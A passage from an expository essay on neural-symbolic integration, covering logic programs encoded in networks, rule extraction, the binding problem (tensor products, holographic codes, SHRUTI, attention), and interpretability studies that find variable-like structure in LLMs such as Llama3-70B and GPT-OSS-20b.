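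Training can also destroy the rules. Suppose the unit for c ← a, b starts with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and training changes these to 1.2, 0.4 and 1.1. The unit now fires whenever a is true, regardless of b, so its rule has become c ← a. The new rule may be a correction or a mistake. In *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a list of open problems, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler include the risk that training erases the initial knowledge instead of being guided by it. They wanted learning and background knowledge to interact continuously, but wrote that how to achieve this was "entirely unclear".

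### Reading rules out again

In principle, anyone can turn a network of threshold units back into a propositional program by trying every combination of true and false inputs and, for each output unit, writing one rule for each combination that makes it fire. In the network that computes p as (r and s) or (q and t), p is true in seven of the 16 combinations. The seven resulting rules, such as p ← r, s, q, not t, have four conditions each and still have to be simplified to the original two. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations.

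Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduced the number of input combinations to test by ordering them. If all the weights into a unit are positive and it fires when a and b are true, it must also fire when a, b and c are true, so the method can skip that case. For a restricted class called regular networks, they proved the method sound and complete, meaning that every extracted rule is true of the network and no rule is missing. For other networks they kept only soundness, so the rules may leave out some of what the network does. In their tests, the rules agreed very closely with the networks.

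Rules can agree closely with a network and still be hard to read. A network with 30 inputs and 30 hidden units can compute whether an odd number of its inputs are true. Hidden unit k fires if at least k inputs are true, and the output unit adds the hidden units with alternating weights of 1 and −1. Rules that mention only the inputs need more than 500 million (2²⁹) lines, because changing any one input changes the answer. A person could express the same function in about 60 rules by introducing 30 new statements that track whether the count so far is odd, as the two-state machine does. A good extraction method therefore has to invent useful concepts as well as list conditions.

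In *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann describes recasting extraction in 2005 as an inductive logic programming problem, and recalls that "not many people cared about the topic" at the time.

### McCarthy's complaint

Everything so far treats statements as indivisible, and the logician and AI pioneer John McCarthy thought networks were stuck at that level. McCarthy (1987) complained of a "unary or even propositional fixation" in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a reply to Smolensky drafted in 1987 and published in 1988. A unary statement is about one thing, as in "this room has a stove".

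McCarthy's example was a network by Rumelhart, Smolensky and others that classified rooms by their features. A list of one room's features is not enough to identify a butler's pantry, because a butler's pantry is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy suspected that recognising one would require a completely different network, with nothing reusable from the old one. He wanted representations that people could extend to cover new phenomena, a property he called elaboration tolerance.

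McCarthy also discussed NETtalk, a network with about 20,000 weights that learned to pronounce written English but could not learn by being told a fact. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound in romanised Chinese can use the fact immediately, surely without adjusting thousands of connections.

The second example is now a weak criticism of networks in general, because users routinely give LLMs new conventions in a prompt without changing the weights. The first requires relations and variables, which the 1994 method can handle only clumsily.

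For the grandparent rule in a family of 100 people, the method needs a separate statement for every pair of people and a separate rule for every choice of x, y and z, which makes 100³ = 1,000,000 hidden units. The translation is still exact, but it turns one short rule into a million unrelated ones, and training one of them has no effect on the others. Adding one person to the family would require another 30,301 hidden units.

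### Infinitely many facts in one number

Without a limit on the number of things, no finite network can have a unit for every statement. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler used this program as their example:

- Even(0)
- Even(s(x)) ← Odd(x)
- Odd(x) ← not Even(x)

Here s(x) is the number after x. Under the rules, 0 is even, the number after an odd number is even, and a number is odd if it isn't even. The rules cover infinitely many numbers, so the program has infinitely many ground atoms (statements without variables).

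The solution, which Hölldobler, Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr proposed in 1999, is to encode a set of statements as one real number. The statements go into a list: Even(0), Odd(0), Even(1), Odd(1), and so on. The statement in position k adds 4⁻ᵏ to the total if it is true and nothing if it is false. In the correct answer, the statements in positions 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on are true, so the code is 1/4 + 1/256 + 1/1024 + …, or about 0.2549. Different sets have different codes, and sets that agree on the early statements have codes that are close together.

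The operator T then becomes an ordinary function from numbers to numbers. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0, the code for the empty set, gives 0.3167, 0.2708, 0.2510, 0.2539, 0.2551 and so on, approaching 0.2549. Each pass permanently settles at least one more statement on the list. This is the same argument as for acyclic programs with finitely many statements, except that here the process never finishes.

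In 1989, Ken-Ichi Funahashi published a theorem showing that a network with one hidden layer of smooth units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of numbers as closely as one likes. T becomes a continuous function for acyclic programs of this kind, so some network can approximate it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the weights, and nobody could construct such a network from a given program until Bader and others worked out a method in the following years.

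The constructed networks encode statements in the digits of a number, and an ordinary computer keeps only about 53 binary digits. Each statement uses two of them, so one number can hold only about 26 statements, and the list in the example would stop at Odd(12). Bader and colleagues therefore spread the statements over several numbers, for instance with the "even" statements in one and the "odd" ones in another.

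The second drawback is the size of their network, which needs a hidden unit for every possible set of the statements it covers. For 20 statements, that is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 units, whereas the propositional method uses one unit per rule. On small cases, however, their prototype learned logic programs from examples, still worked after losing some units, and converged to the right set of statements.

Even approximating T accurately everywhere requires T to be continuous. Hitzler and colleagues proved that T is continuous exactly when, for any given set of statements, a finite part of the set is enough to determine whether T makes a particular conclusion true. The grandparent rule fails this test if there is no limit on the number of people, because Alice may be Charlie's grandmother through any person, including someone whose statements are a billion places down the list. Two sets of facts can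 therefore have almost identical codes although Grandparent(Alice, Charlie) follows from only one of them, so no network of this kind can be accurate everywhere. *A Note on the Relationships between Logic Programs and Neural Networks* (Hitzler and Seda, 2000) proves a weaker result for the general case, roughly that the network can be accurate except on a small portion of possible inputs.

### What was particular to 2009

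Hitzler and Kühnberger's premise is too strong for propositional logic. Fifteen years before they wrote, researchers could turn any propositional logic program into an equivalent network of about the same size and study how fast it reasoned. They could also train the network, although training might not preserve the rules.

For logic with variables, much of the distance between the two traditions came from a lack of work. Hitzler said in a 2009 talk that there was "hardly any work" on integration at this level and that no one had ever tried to extract such rules from a trained network. Hara and Watanabe have since done this for the grandparent relation, with proofs, though only in tiny networks. Bader and colleagues complained that the existing systems were more or less unrelated to one another and that every application they had seen was a toy. They wanted a layered theory specifying, for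 each kind of logic, what network it needs, how fast the network runs, how it learns, and how its rules can be extracted. Hitzler admitted that the field had methods but still needed to find problems to apply them to. The claim that symbolic knowledge at the level of AGI was far beyond networks is also out of date, at least as a description of what LLMs can do.

The gap between the two traditions is also partly mathematical. A continuous function cannot represent a jump, and a network with one unit per statement cannot cover infinitely many statements. The problem of infinity is easy to overstate, though, since no brain or laptop stores infinitely many facts either. When critics objected that infinity was irrelevant to the brain, Hitzler agreed and asked them to suggest something better.

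A logic program needs only finite memory because it stores the grandparent rule once and substitutes names for x, y and z as needed. The 1994 network has to store a copy of the rule for every choice of names, and the encoding into real numbers avoids the copies only by approximating all the conclusions at once. To store the rule once, a network would have to attach names to variables temporarily, which neither method does.

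## How a network can represent structure: the binding problem

To apply the grandparent rule, a network has to record temporarily that x is Alice, y is Bob and z is Charlie. Binding means recording which item fills which position in a structure. The binding problem is the question of how a network can do this using only the activity levels of its units.

Adding up codes for the words does not work. Suppose that a network has a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word, and codes a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, take the sentence "cats chase dogs", whose code would be

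e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs)

If a network represents a sentence by adding the codes for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same code, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Vision has the same problem, because a red triangle beside a blue square has the same features as a blue triangle beside a red square. Logic uses variables to avoid this confusion. In the notation of *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020), the first scene is red(x), triangle(x), blue(y), square(y).

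Every account of how neurons support symbols needs a solution to the binding problem, because rules for symbols depend on the position each symbol occupies. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that networks only implement a symbolic mind, the implementation must include binding. Theorists who reject symbols altogether must still explain how people distinguish the two sentences about cats and dogs.

Some connectionists in the 1980s expected networks to learn to represent structure, as children do. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave several replies. One was that the learning methods of the time were too weak, which is no longer true. Another, which also applies to LLMs, was that theorists would still have to explain how a trained network represents structure, and that observing far simpler trained networks had not been enough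 to explain them.

### Tensor products

The crudest solution is a separate unit for each combination, such as "cats as subject". A network with 10,000 nouns and two positions would need 20,000 units, and nothing would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object". Another solution is a separate group of units for each position. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, used seven groups to read seven letters at a time. The same letter then has unrelated codes in different positions, and the network has no units for an eighth letter.

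Smolensky showed that both solutions are special cases of one method, the tensor product representation. It gives a vector to each position, called a role, and to each item that occupies a position, called a filler. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler and a role is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is f_i · r_j. The network represents a whole structure by adding the matrices of its filler-role pairs.

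Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The verb would need a third role, so leave it out to keep the matrices small. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the two sentences become:

- **cats chase dogs:** cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1) = (1, 0; 0, 1)
- **dogs chase cats:** dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = (0, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 0) = (0, 1; 1, 0)

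The codes now differ, and the network can recover each filler by multiplying the matrix by the vector for its role. For the subject of the first sentence, the top row gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0·1 + 1·0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The same multiplication for the second sentence gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

A network can bind fillers to roles with one binding unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies their activities. The same connections, run back from the binding units to the filler units, recover a filler. Because the vector for cats is the same in every role, a network that can represent one of the two sentences can also represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists to explain this pattern.

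Recovery is harder when the role vectors overlap. If subject stays (1, 0) but object becomes (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0; 1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the subject vector gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of cats and dogs. But multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is cats. That vector works because its dot product with subject is 1 and its dot product with object is 0. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Recovery is then exact if each role has only one filler.

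Linearly independent role vectors require at least as many role units as roles. Suppose a designer adds a verb role to the original two and codes it as (1, 1), the sum of subject and object. "Chase" in the verb role then has the same matrix as "chase" in the subject and object roles at once, so no method can tell them apart.

A network can have any number of roles if its designer accepts some error. Smolensky calculated how much the fillers interfere when the role vectors have random directions and the network recovers each filler using its own role vector. The combined interference from the other fillers is as strong as the correct filler when the network stores about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 role-filler pairs, where N is the number of role units. This is 13 pairs for 100 role units and 126 for 10,000. The estimate is pessimistic because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

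The binding problem also returns when a network holds two sentences at once. The matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, (1, 1; 1, 1), as the matrices for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". One remedy in Smolensky's paper is to use roles that mention the neighbouring item, such as "chaser of dogs" in place of "subject". Another is to bind each sentence as a whole to a further role.

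### The cost of nesting

In "Mary knows that cats chase dogs", cats is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of "knows". The natural code for cats is cats ⊗ subject ⊗ object, a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size by the number of role dimensions. If words have 100 dimensions and roles have 2, a word needs 200 numbers at depth 1, 800 at depth 3, and 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 at depth 10.

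With two roles, ten levels allow 1,024 positions, so the network has 100 numbers for each. Exact recovery by this kind of multiplication needs at least that many if any position may hold any vector. But a real sentence with ten nested clauses fills only a few of those positions, so the network has capacity for a huge number of structures that it never has to hold.

In return, some operations on nested structures become very simple. Smolensky treated a tree as a left and a right branch, each of which may branch again. He proved that one linear transformation, which a single layer of connections can compute, turns the code for a tree into the code for its left branch, and that another does the same for the right branch. A network can also find in one step where a given word occurs in the tree, whereas an ordinary program would search branch by branch.

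### Codes of fixed size

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, keep the code the same size however deep the structure is. They replace the tensor product with circular convolution, which *Quantum Aspects of Semantic Analysis and Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* describes as its "compressed form". If f and r each have n numbers, the result c also has n:

c_k = Σ_j f_j · r_(k−j)

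The index k − j wraps around, so −1 means the last position. Each c_k is therefore the sum of several entries of the tensor product matrix. In the example with two-number vectors, c_0 adds the top-left and bottom-right entries, and c_1 adds the other two. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2), so the sentences remain distinct. But "cats as subject" and "dogs as object" both become (1, 0), so this code can't show which of them the network is representing.

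Long random vectors make exact collisions like this extremely unlikely, but recovery gives the right word plus noise, so the system must compare the result with a list of known words and pick the closest. With k pairs in a vector of n numbers, the right word scores about 1, and a wrong word typically scores within about √(k/n) of zero. For 10 pairs and 1,000 numbers, that is 0.1, and mistakes are rare. For 10 pairs and 100 numbers, it is about 0.3, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 words a few dozen wrong ones would outscore the right one.

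Several related schemes are now called vector symbolic architectures. In one of them, vectors contain only 1 and −1, and binding multiplies them entry by entry. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* points out that binding with the same vector twice cancels out. For example, the variable (1, −1, 1, −1) and the value (1, 1, −1, −1) bind to (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying the result by the variable gives back the value. Variables and values are the same kind of vector, so a value in one binding can serve as a variable in another.

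A network can also learn a compressed code. Bader and Hitzler describe Jordan Pollack's 1990 method, which trains a network with eight inputs, four hidden units and eight outputs to reproduce its input, a pair of four-number vectors. The four hidden activities become the code for the pair. That code can then be half of another pair, and so on up a tree. To recover the tree, the network has to stop unpacking when it reaches a single word, but small errors can make that point very hard to detect.

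### Binding by timing

Units that fire in bursts can use time to bind. In SHRUTI, which Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde published in 1993, an item and the position that it fills fire at the same moment in a repeating cycle. Bader and Hitzler illustrate the system with rules about ownership, among them:

- Owns(y, z) ← Gives(x, y, z)
- Can-sell(x, y) ← Owns(x, y)

The network also stores the fact Gives(John, Josephine, book). Each relation has one unit for each of its positions. When the network is asked whether Josephine can sell the book, the unit for Josephine fires together with the first position of Can-sell, and the unit for the book fires together with the second position, slightly later in the cycle. Connections pass both rhythms to the two positions of Owns, and from there to the second and third positions of Gives. Those two positions now fire in time with the units for Josephine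 and the book, which matches the stored fact, so the answer is yes. Unlike the 1994 translation of logic programs, the network stores each rule once, as a few connections, and uses timing to represent which name fills which position.

Timing can keep only a few items apart. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and firings must be 5 milliseconds apart to count as different, the cycle has room for five items. Rules that use one relation twice are also a problem. The grandparent rule needs Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z) at the same time, so the first position of Parent would have to fire in time with both x and y. Designers can add a second set of units for Parent, but Bader and Hitzler still count the repeated use of rules among SHRUTI's limits. SHRUTI also covers only part of function-free logic, so it could not express the program for even numbers, which uses s(x) for the number after x. Binding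 by timing can be added to networks that learn, and the computational linguist James Henderson argued in the 1990s that this made them powerful enough to account for the regularities of language.

### Attention

A transformer, the design behind LLMs, avoids much of the problem by never adding all the words of a sentence into one vector. Each word keeps a vector of its own, which also carries information about its position. A mechanism called attention lets the network fetch information from one word while it processes another. From each word's vector, the network computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. For a word with query q, attention returns a weighted average of the values v_j of the words available to it:

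output = Σ_j a_j · v_j, where a_j = e^(q·k_j) / Σ_i e^(q·k_i)

When the network processes "chase", a query that matches the keys of subjects fetches the value for cats. Without the exponentials, this is the same calculation as in Smolensky's method, because the sum Σ_j (q·k_j) · v_j equals the matrix Σ_j v_j ⊗ k_j multiplied by q. The keys act as roles and the values as fillers.

Three keys of length 1 in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart, are not linearly independent, so a tensor product could not recover all three fillers exactly. But in attention, a query ten times the first key scores 10 with that key and −5 with each of the others, and the exponentials then give the first value more than 99.9999 per cent of the weight. Attention can do this because it stores the values separately and compares the query with each key before adding the values together.

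Attention needs memory and computation that grow with the length of the text. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 sets of vectors. If each word attends to itself and to all earlier words, one attention operation makes about 500,000 comparisons. Attention also has no built-in way to represent a subject, so the network has to learn keys that mark subjects, and its design does not guarantee that a new word will get the right key. It has no built-in code for nesting either. If "cats" is the subject of a clause inside another clause, the single vector for "cats" has to record this, and the binding problem recurs inside that vector.

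Explicit roles seem to help a little. Smolensky (2019) presented a transformer that adds a role vector to each item it retrieves, which Imanol Schlag and others had tested on school mathematics problems. After equal training, it solved 80.7 per cent of problems like those in training, compared with 77.4 per cent for the ordinary transformer. On problems beyond the training range, the roles made almost no difference: the transformer with roles solved 52.5 per cent and the ordinary one 52.0 per cent.

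| Method | What it can hold | What it can't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Any filler in any role, exactly, if the role vectors are independent | Deep nesting at a practical size |
| Holographic representation | Nested structures in a vector of fixed size | Many pairs without errors |
| SHRUTI | A few items at a time, passed through rules that it stores once | Several uses of one relation at once, unless it has extra units |
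| Attention | Every word in the text that the model is processing | Anything outside that text |

### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected tensor products as an answer to the systematicity argument. In a symbolic system, writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack". In a tensor product code, the binding units can hold (1, 0; 0, 1) for "cats chase dogs", but the pattern (1, 0) for cats need not be active anywhere, as Guarini (1996) explains in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, a defence of Smolensky. Fodor and McLaughlin insisted that the parts of a thought must have effects of their own if they are to explain anything, and a pattern that isn't active seems unable to have any.

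Smolensky answered that the same state has two correct descriptions. At the lower level it is a pattern of activity, and the laws for individual units determine what happens next. At the higher level it is a structure of symbols, which explains why the behaviour is systematic, although the symbols do not act on the units. Fodor (1997) wrote in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)* that this sounded "suspiciously like the offer of a free lunch".

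Fodor's complaint is fair if the symbolic description is only a convenient way for scientists to talk. But "cats" may have an effect even if it has no separate pattern. When two people push a car, it responds only to the total force, yet it slows down when one of them stops. The test is whether changing only one part of the code changes the behaviour as the symbolic description predicts.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique division into parts. The matrix (1, 0; 0, 1) is the sum of cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object, but it is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (½, ½) and (1, −1) ⊗ (½, −½). Guarini replied that the same question arises for symbolic systems, since the letters of "Jack loves Jill" can also be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In both cases, the design of the system determines which parts count.

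That reply works for a network that someone designed with known fillers and roles. For a trained network, or a brain, researchers have to find out which parts count, and they can test this by editing the code. They could subtract cats ⊗ subject and add dogs ⊗ subject to get (0, 0; 1, 1), the code for "dogs chase dogs". If the rest of the network then responds as it would to that sentence, and comparable edits to arbitrary parts do not have such orderly effects, the words and roles are real causal parts of the network. McCoy and colleagues report that edits of this kind change an LLM's behaviour as predicted.

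Such an experiment could not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's third objection, which is about necessity. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb exactly when it can represent bRa. But he could just as well wire one to represent aRb exactly when it can represent some unrelated thought, whereas they thought a symbolic mind that can represent aRb must also be able to represent bRa. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system could meet this requirement if their argument was right. Guarini answered that the term "connectionist architecture" is too vague, and that a network built on tensor products, with vectors for a, R, b and their roles, is guaranteed to be able to represent both. In his 2019 talk, Smolensky added that symbolic theories do not explain systematicity either, but stipulate it. The grammar in which only Ann may introduce people supports his point.

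A successful tensor product network may still be a symbolic system. Guarini holds that it is not, because only the laws for individual units describe its behaviour completely. That is true of the loose, parallel processing that Smolensky wanted for language. But Smolensky's own theorems show that when the network takes a tree apart, it matches the symbolic operation exactly, and a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reasonably call that an implementation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* similarly argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument fails but their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample.

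The objection about necessity would be much weaker if networks reliably learned to use roles and fillers without being designed to.

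## Symbolic structure found inside trained networks

Designers don't build vectors for roles and fillers into LLMs. If LLMs use such vectors, they learned them from data, and researchers have to find them among billions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record and alter a trained network's internal activity to try to work out how it computes its answers. For example, they can edit parts of a vector to test whether each part has its own effect.

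Much of this work concerns attention heads. Each layer of a transformer runs many attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. Griffiths and colleagues count induction heads among the field's important and reproducible findings. An induction head is a little like a rule because it does the same thing for any word, but it works on particular words and has no variables.

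### Variables in Llama3-70B

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, Meta's open-weight LLM. They gave it sequences that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. An ABA prompt might contain "lamp fork lamp", then "moon tax moon", then "river shoe", and the correct next word is "river". Under ABB, the examples would be "lamp fork fork" and "moon tax tax", and the answer would be "shoe". They chose the words at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words could not help. Llama3-70B got 95 per cent right. Marcus and others had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

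Yang and colleagues found three kinds of heads that together do the task:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. Their output records which position matched and mostly leaves out the word itself. The final "lamp" in "lamp fork lamp" thus gets a code for the variable A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the codes from the two finished examples and predict that the next item is another A.
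- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, turn the predicted variable back into a word by fetching whatever fills position A in the unfinished example, which is "river".

Programmers call the last step dereferencing, which means looking up the value that a variable currently holds.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the output of the symbol abstraction heads from one run of the model into another. Suppose the altered run has the examples "lamp fork lamp" and "moon tax moon" and ends with "river shoe", while the source run has "fork lamp lamp" and "tax moon moon" and ends with "shoe river". The examples end with the same words in both runs, and the correct answer is "river" in both, but "lamp" repeats the first word in the altered run and the second word in the source run. If the heads carried the word "lamp", copying their output would change nothing. If they carry a variable,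 the altered run should continue with its own second word, "shoe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. The copied output did push the model towards that answer.

The same swap at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and reversed the last two words, so the runs differed only in the word the model had to produce.

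Copying shows that these heads can change the answer but not that the model depends on them. Yang and colleagues therefore switched heads off one after another, starting with those that had the largest effect. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability by a similar amount.

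Each of these two experiments used only about 20 prompts, and the task has two rules and three-word sequences. The variables also carried traces of specific words. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also slightly when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that such traces might explain why an LLM can handle an argument about one subject but fail at an argument of the same form about another, as people also do.

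The mechanism does not seem to be limited to one model. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three families of models, operating well before the models were accurate. The contribution of individual attention heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to ten. Accuracy with a single example was 17 per cent, and copying activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised it to 88 per cent. The examples therefore seem to strengthen a mechanism already formed in training.

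### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Yang and colleagues studied the heads that do the computing. McCoy and colleagues asked what form the vectors have that pass from layer to layer. Their hypothesis is that these vectors are tensor products in disguise, and their method, called DISCOVER, tests it by substitution:

1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles an input contains.
2. They run the network on many inputs and record its vectors.
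3. They train a vector f for each filler and r for each role, together with a matrix W and an offset b, so that W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b comes as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. On new inputs, they put the result of the formula in place of the network's own vectors and let the rest of the network finish the task.

The matrix W is included because a network may store the same structure in a stretched or rotated form, which later layers can easily undo.

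Such a formula can easily fail. Suppose the roles are positions counted from the left, and write [QMZ] for the code of the list Q, M, Z. Then the codes must satisfy

[QMZ] − [QS] + [VS] = [VMZ]

because subtracting [QS] and adding [VS] replaces Q with V in first position and cancels S. Most ways of turning lists into vectors don't have this property.

McCoy and colleagues first tried DISCOVER on small networks that reversed lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends, such as "first from the left and fourth from the right". With these, all ten networks still produced the correct list at least 99.98 per cent of the time. Roles that counted only from the left did badly, as did a single role for all the letters, which keeps no record of order. But when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so their original order didn't matter, the single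 role worked well. DISCOVER can thus distinguish a network that represents order from one that does not. The good results are not explained by more adjustable numbers, since a scheme that described each letter by its two neighbours had 729 roles instead of 21 and did worse.

McCoy and colleagues then turned to seven LLMs, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to more recent models such as Qwen3-14b and Gemma-3-27b. An LLM has no single vector for a sentence, so they used the vector for the full stop, which comes last. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. This network perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when they replaced the vector with a tensor product that combined three fillers with the roles subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than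 roles based on syntax.

This experiment shows that the LLM's vectors contain the structure, but not that the LLM uses it, because a separate network read the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, without a second network. The six tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. In each of 25 layers, they replaced the vector of every input word, except the fixed wording that all prompts shared, with one computed from the formula, so the model had to answer using these vectors. Its accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

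The formula worked this well only when each vector encoded the earlier words as well as its own. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" also encoded "spy", in a role meaning roughly "subject, as seen from the verb". The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list named x".

### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, researchers should be able to take out one pair and put in another. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. Leaving out the part of the role that depends on which word's vector it is, McCoy and colleagues change a vector v to

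v − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

The words in the prompt do not change. If the vectors have the structure the formula assumes, the model should answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving an adjective this way had the predicted effect 98 per cent of the time. Moving a phrase such as "near the clever gardener", which changes many pairs at once, worked 89.2 per cent of the time. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the filler 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The 31 kinds of edit that McCoy and colleagues tried worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

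They also tested how many vectors an edit has to change. When they replaced one word with another, changing only that word's own vectors worked almost as well as changing every vector that carried information about it. When they moved a word to a new role, changing only its own vectors worked much less well. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place and its position in the structure across many.

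The edits don't rule out that the network has a separate, unanalysed code for each combination, such as "cats as subject", which is the crude scheme that tensor products were meant to avoid. To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula on data that left out certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network's codes for pairs had nothing in common, the formula could only place the unfamiliar fillers by chance. With three unfamiliar fillers there are six arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The formula did far better than this for nearly every network, so the codes for pairs must share parts. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was one of the few exceptions.

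The withheld pairs in this test were new to the formula, but the network had been trained on them, so the result does not show that a network will handle combinations absent from its training. Networks often fail at this. Some that had been trained on the word "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an older method that learns one vector for each word, to explain how a network can have orderly codes and still generalise poorly. Word2vec's vectors were reported to obey king − man + woman ≈ queen. But word2vec is only a table of vectors, and if "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary. The arithmetic holds among words whose vectors were learned in training, and something similar may be true of roles and fillers.

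### When training produces variables

Whether a network develops variables seems to depend mainly on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one finished and one unfinished example in each prompt. Their standard network used the GPT-2 Small design, with 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

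Their test was an edit like those above. They averaged the activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they then subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. They measured it when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy:

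| Rules in the training data | Different words | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% |

In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. If every word is like this, the network can tell the rule from the third word alone, because a third word that only fills role A must end an ABA sequence. Networks trained on such data did very well on similar prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with 10,000 words handled the reversal.

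The difference between the results for 2 and 10 rules could be due to either the number of rules or their length, because the ten rules were patterns of five words, such as ABCBA, and the two rules were patterns of three. The flip rate of 5 per cent also rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training the networks with small vocabularies long after they had become accurate. These networks learned a statistical solution first and a symbolic one later. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights, skipped the statistical phase and had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it was accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution.

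The most surprising result is that attention, which all three of Yang's stages rely on, seems to speed up learning without being necessary. Li and Webb built a network without attention by feeding the vectors of all the words together into one ordinary multi-layer network. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The network without attention could also link names with attributes in a second task, where it read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall".

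The comparison with LLMs is limited in two ways. First, the small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds, and they applied the rule differently. The last position held both words of the unfinished example, and later layers rotated the vector so that the correct word reached the output. Second, with only two rules, the edited variable is a single bit, which is no more than the two-state machine stores. The flip rate shows that a network has an abstract variable, which is only one of the things a symbolic system needs.

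### How a match can mislead

In all three studies, the experimenters had a symbolic account in mind before they looked, which is risky because a match may be easy to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm perfectly with any deep network if they allow any kind of translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

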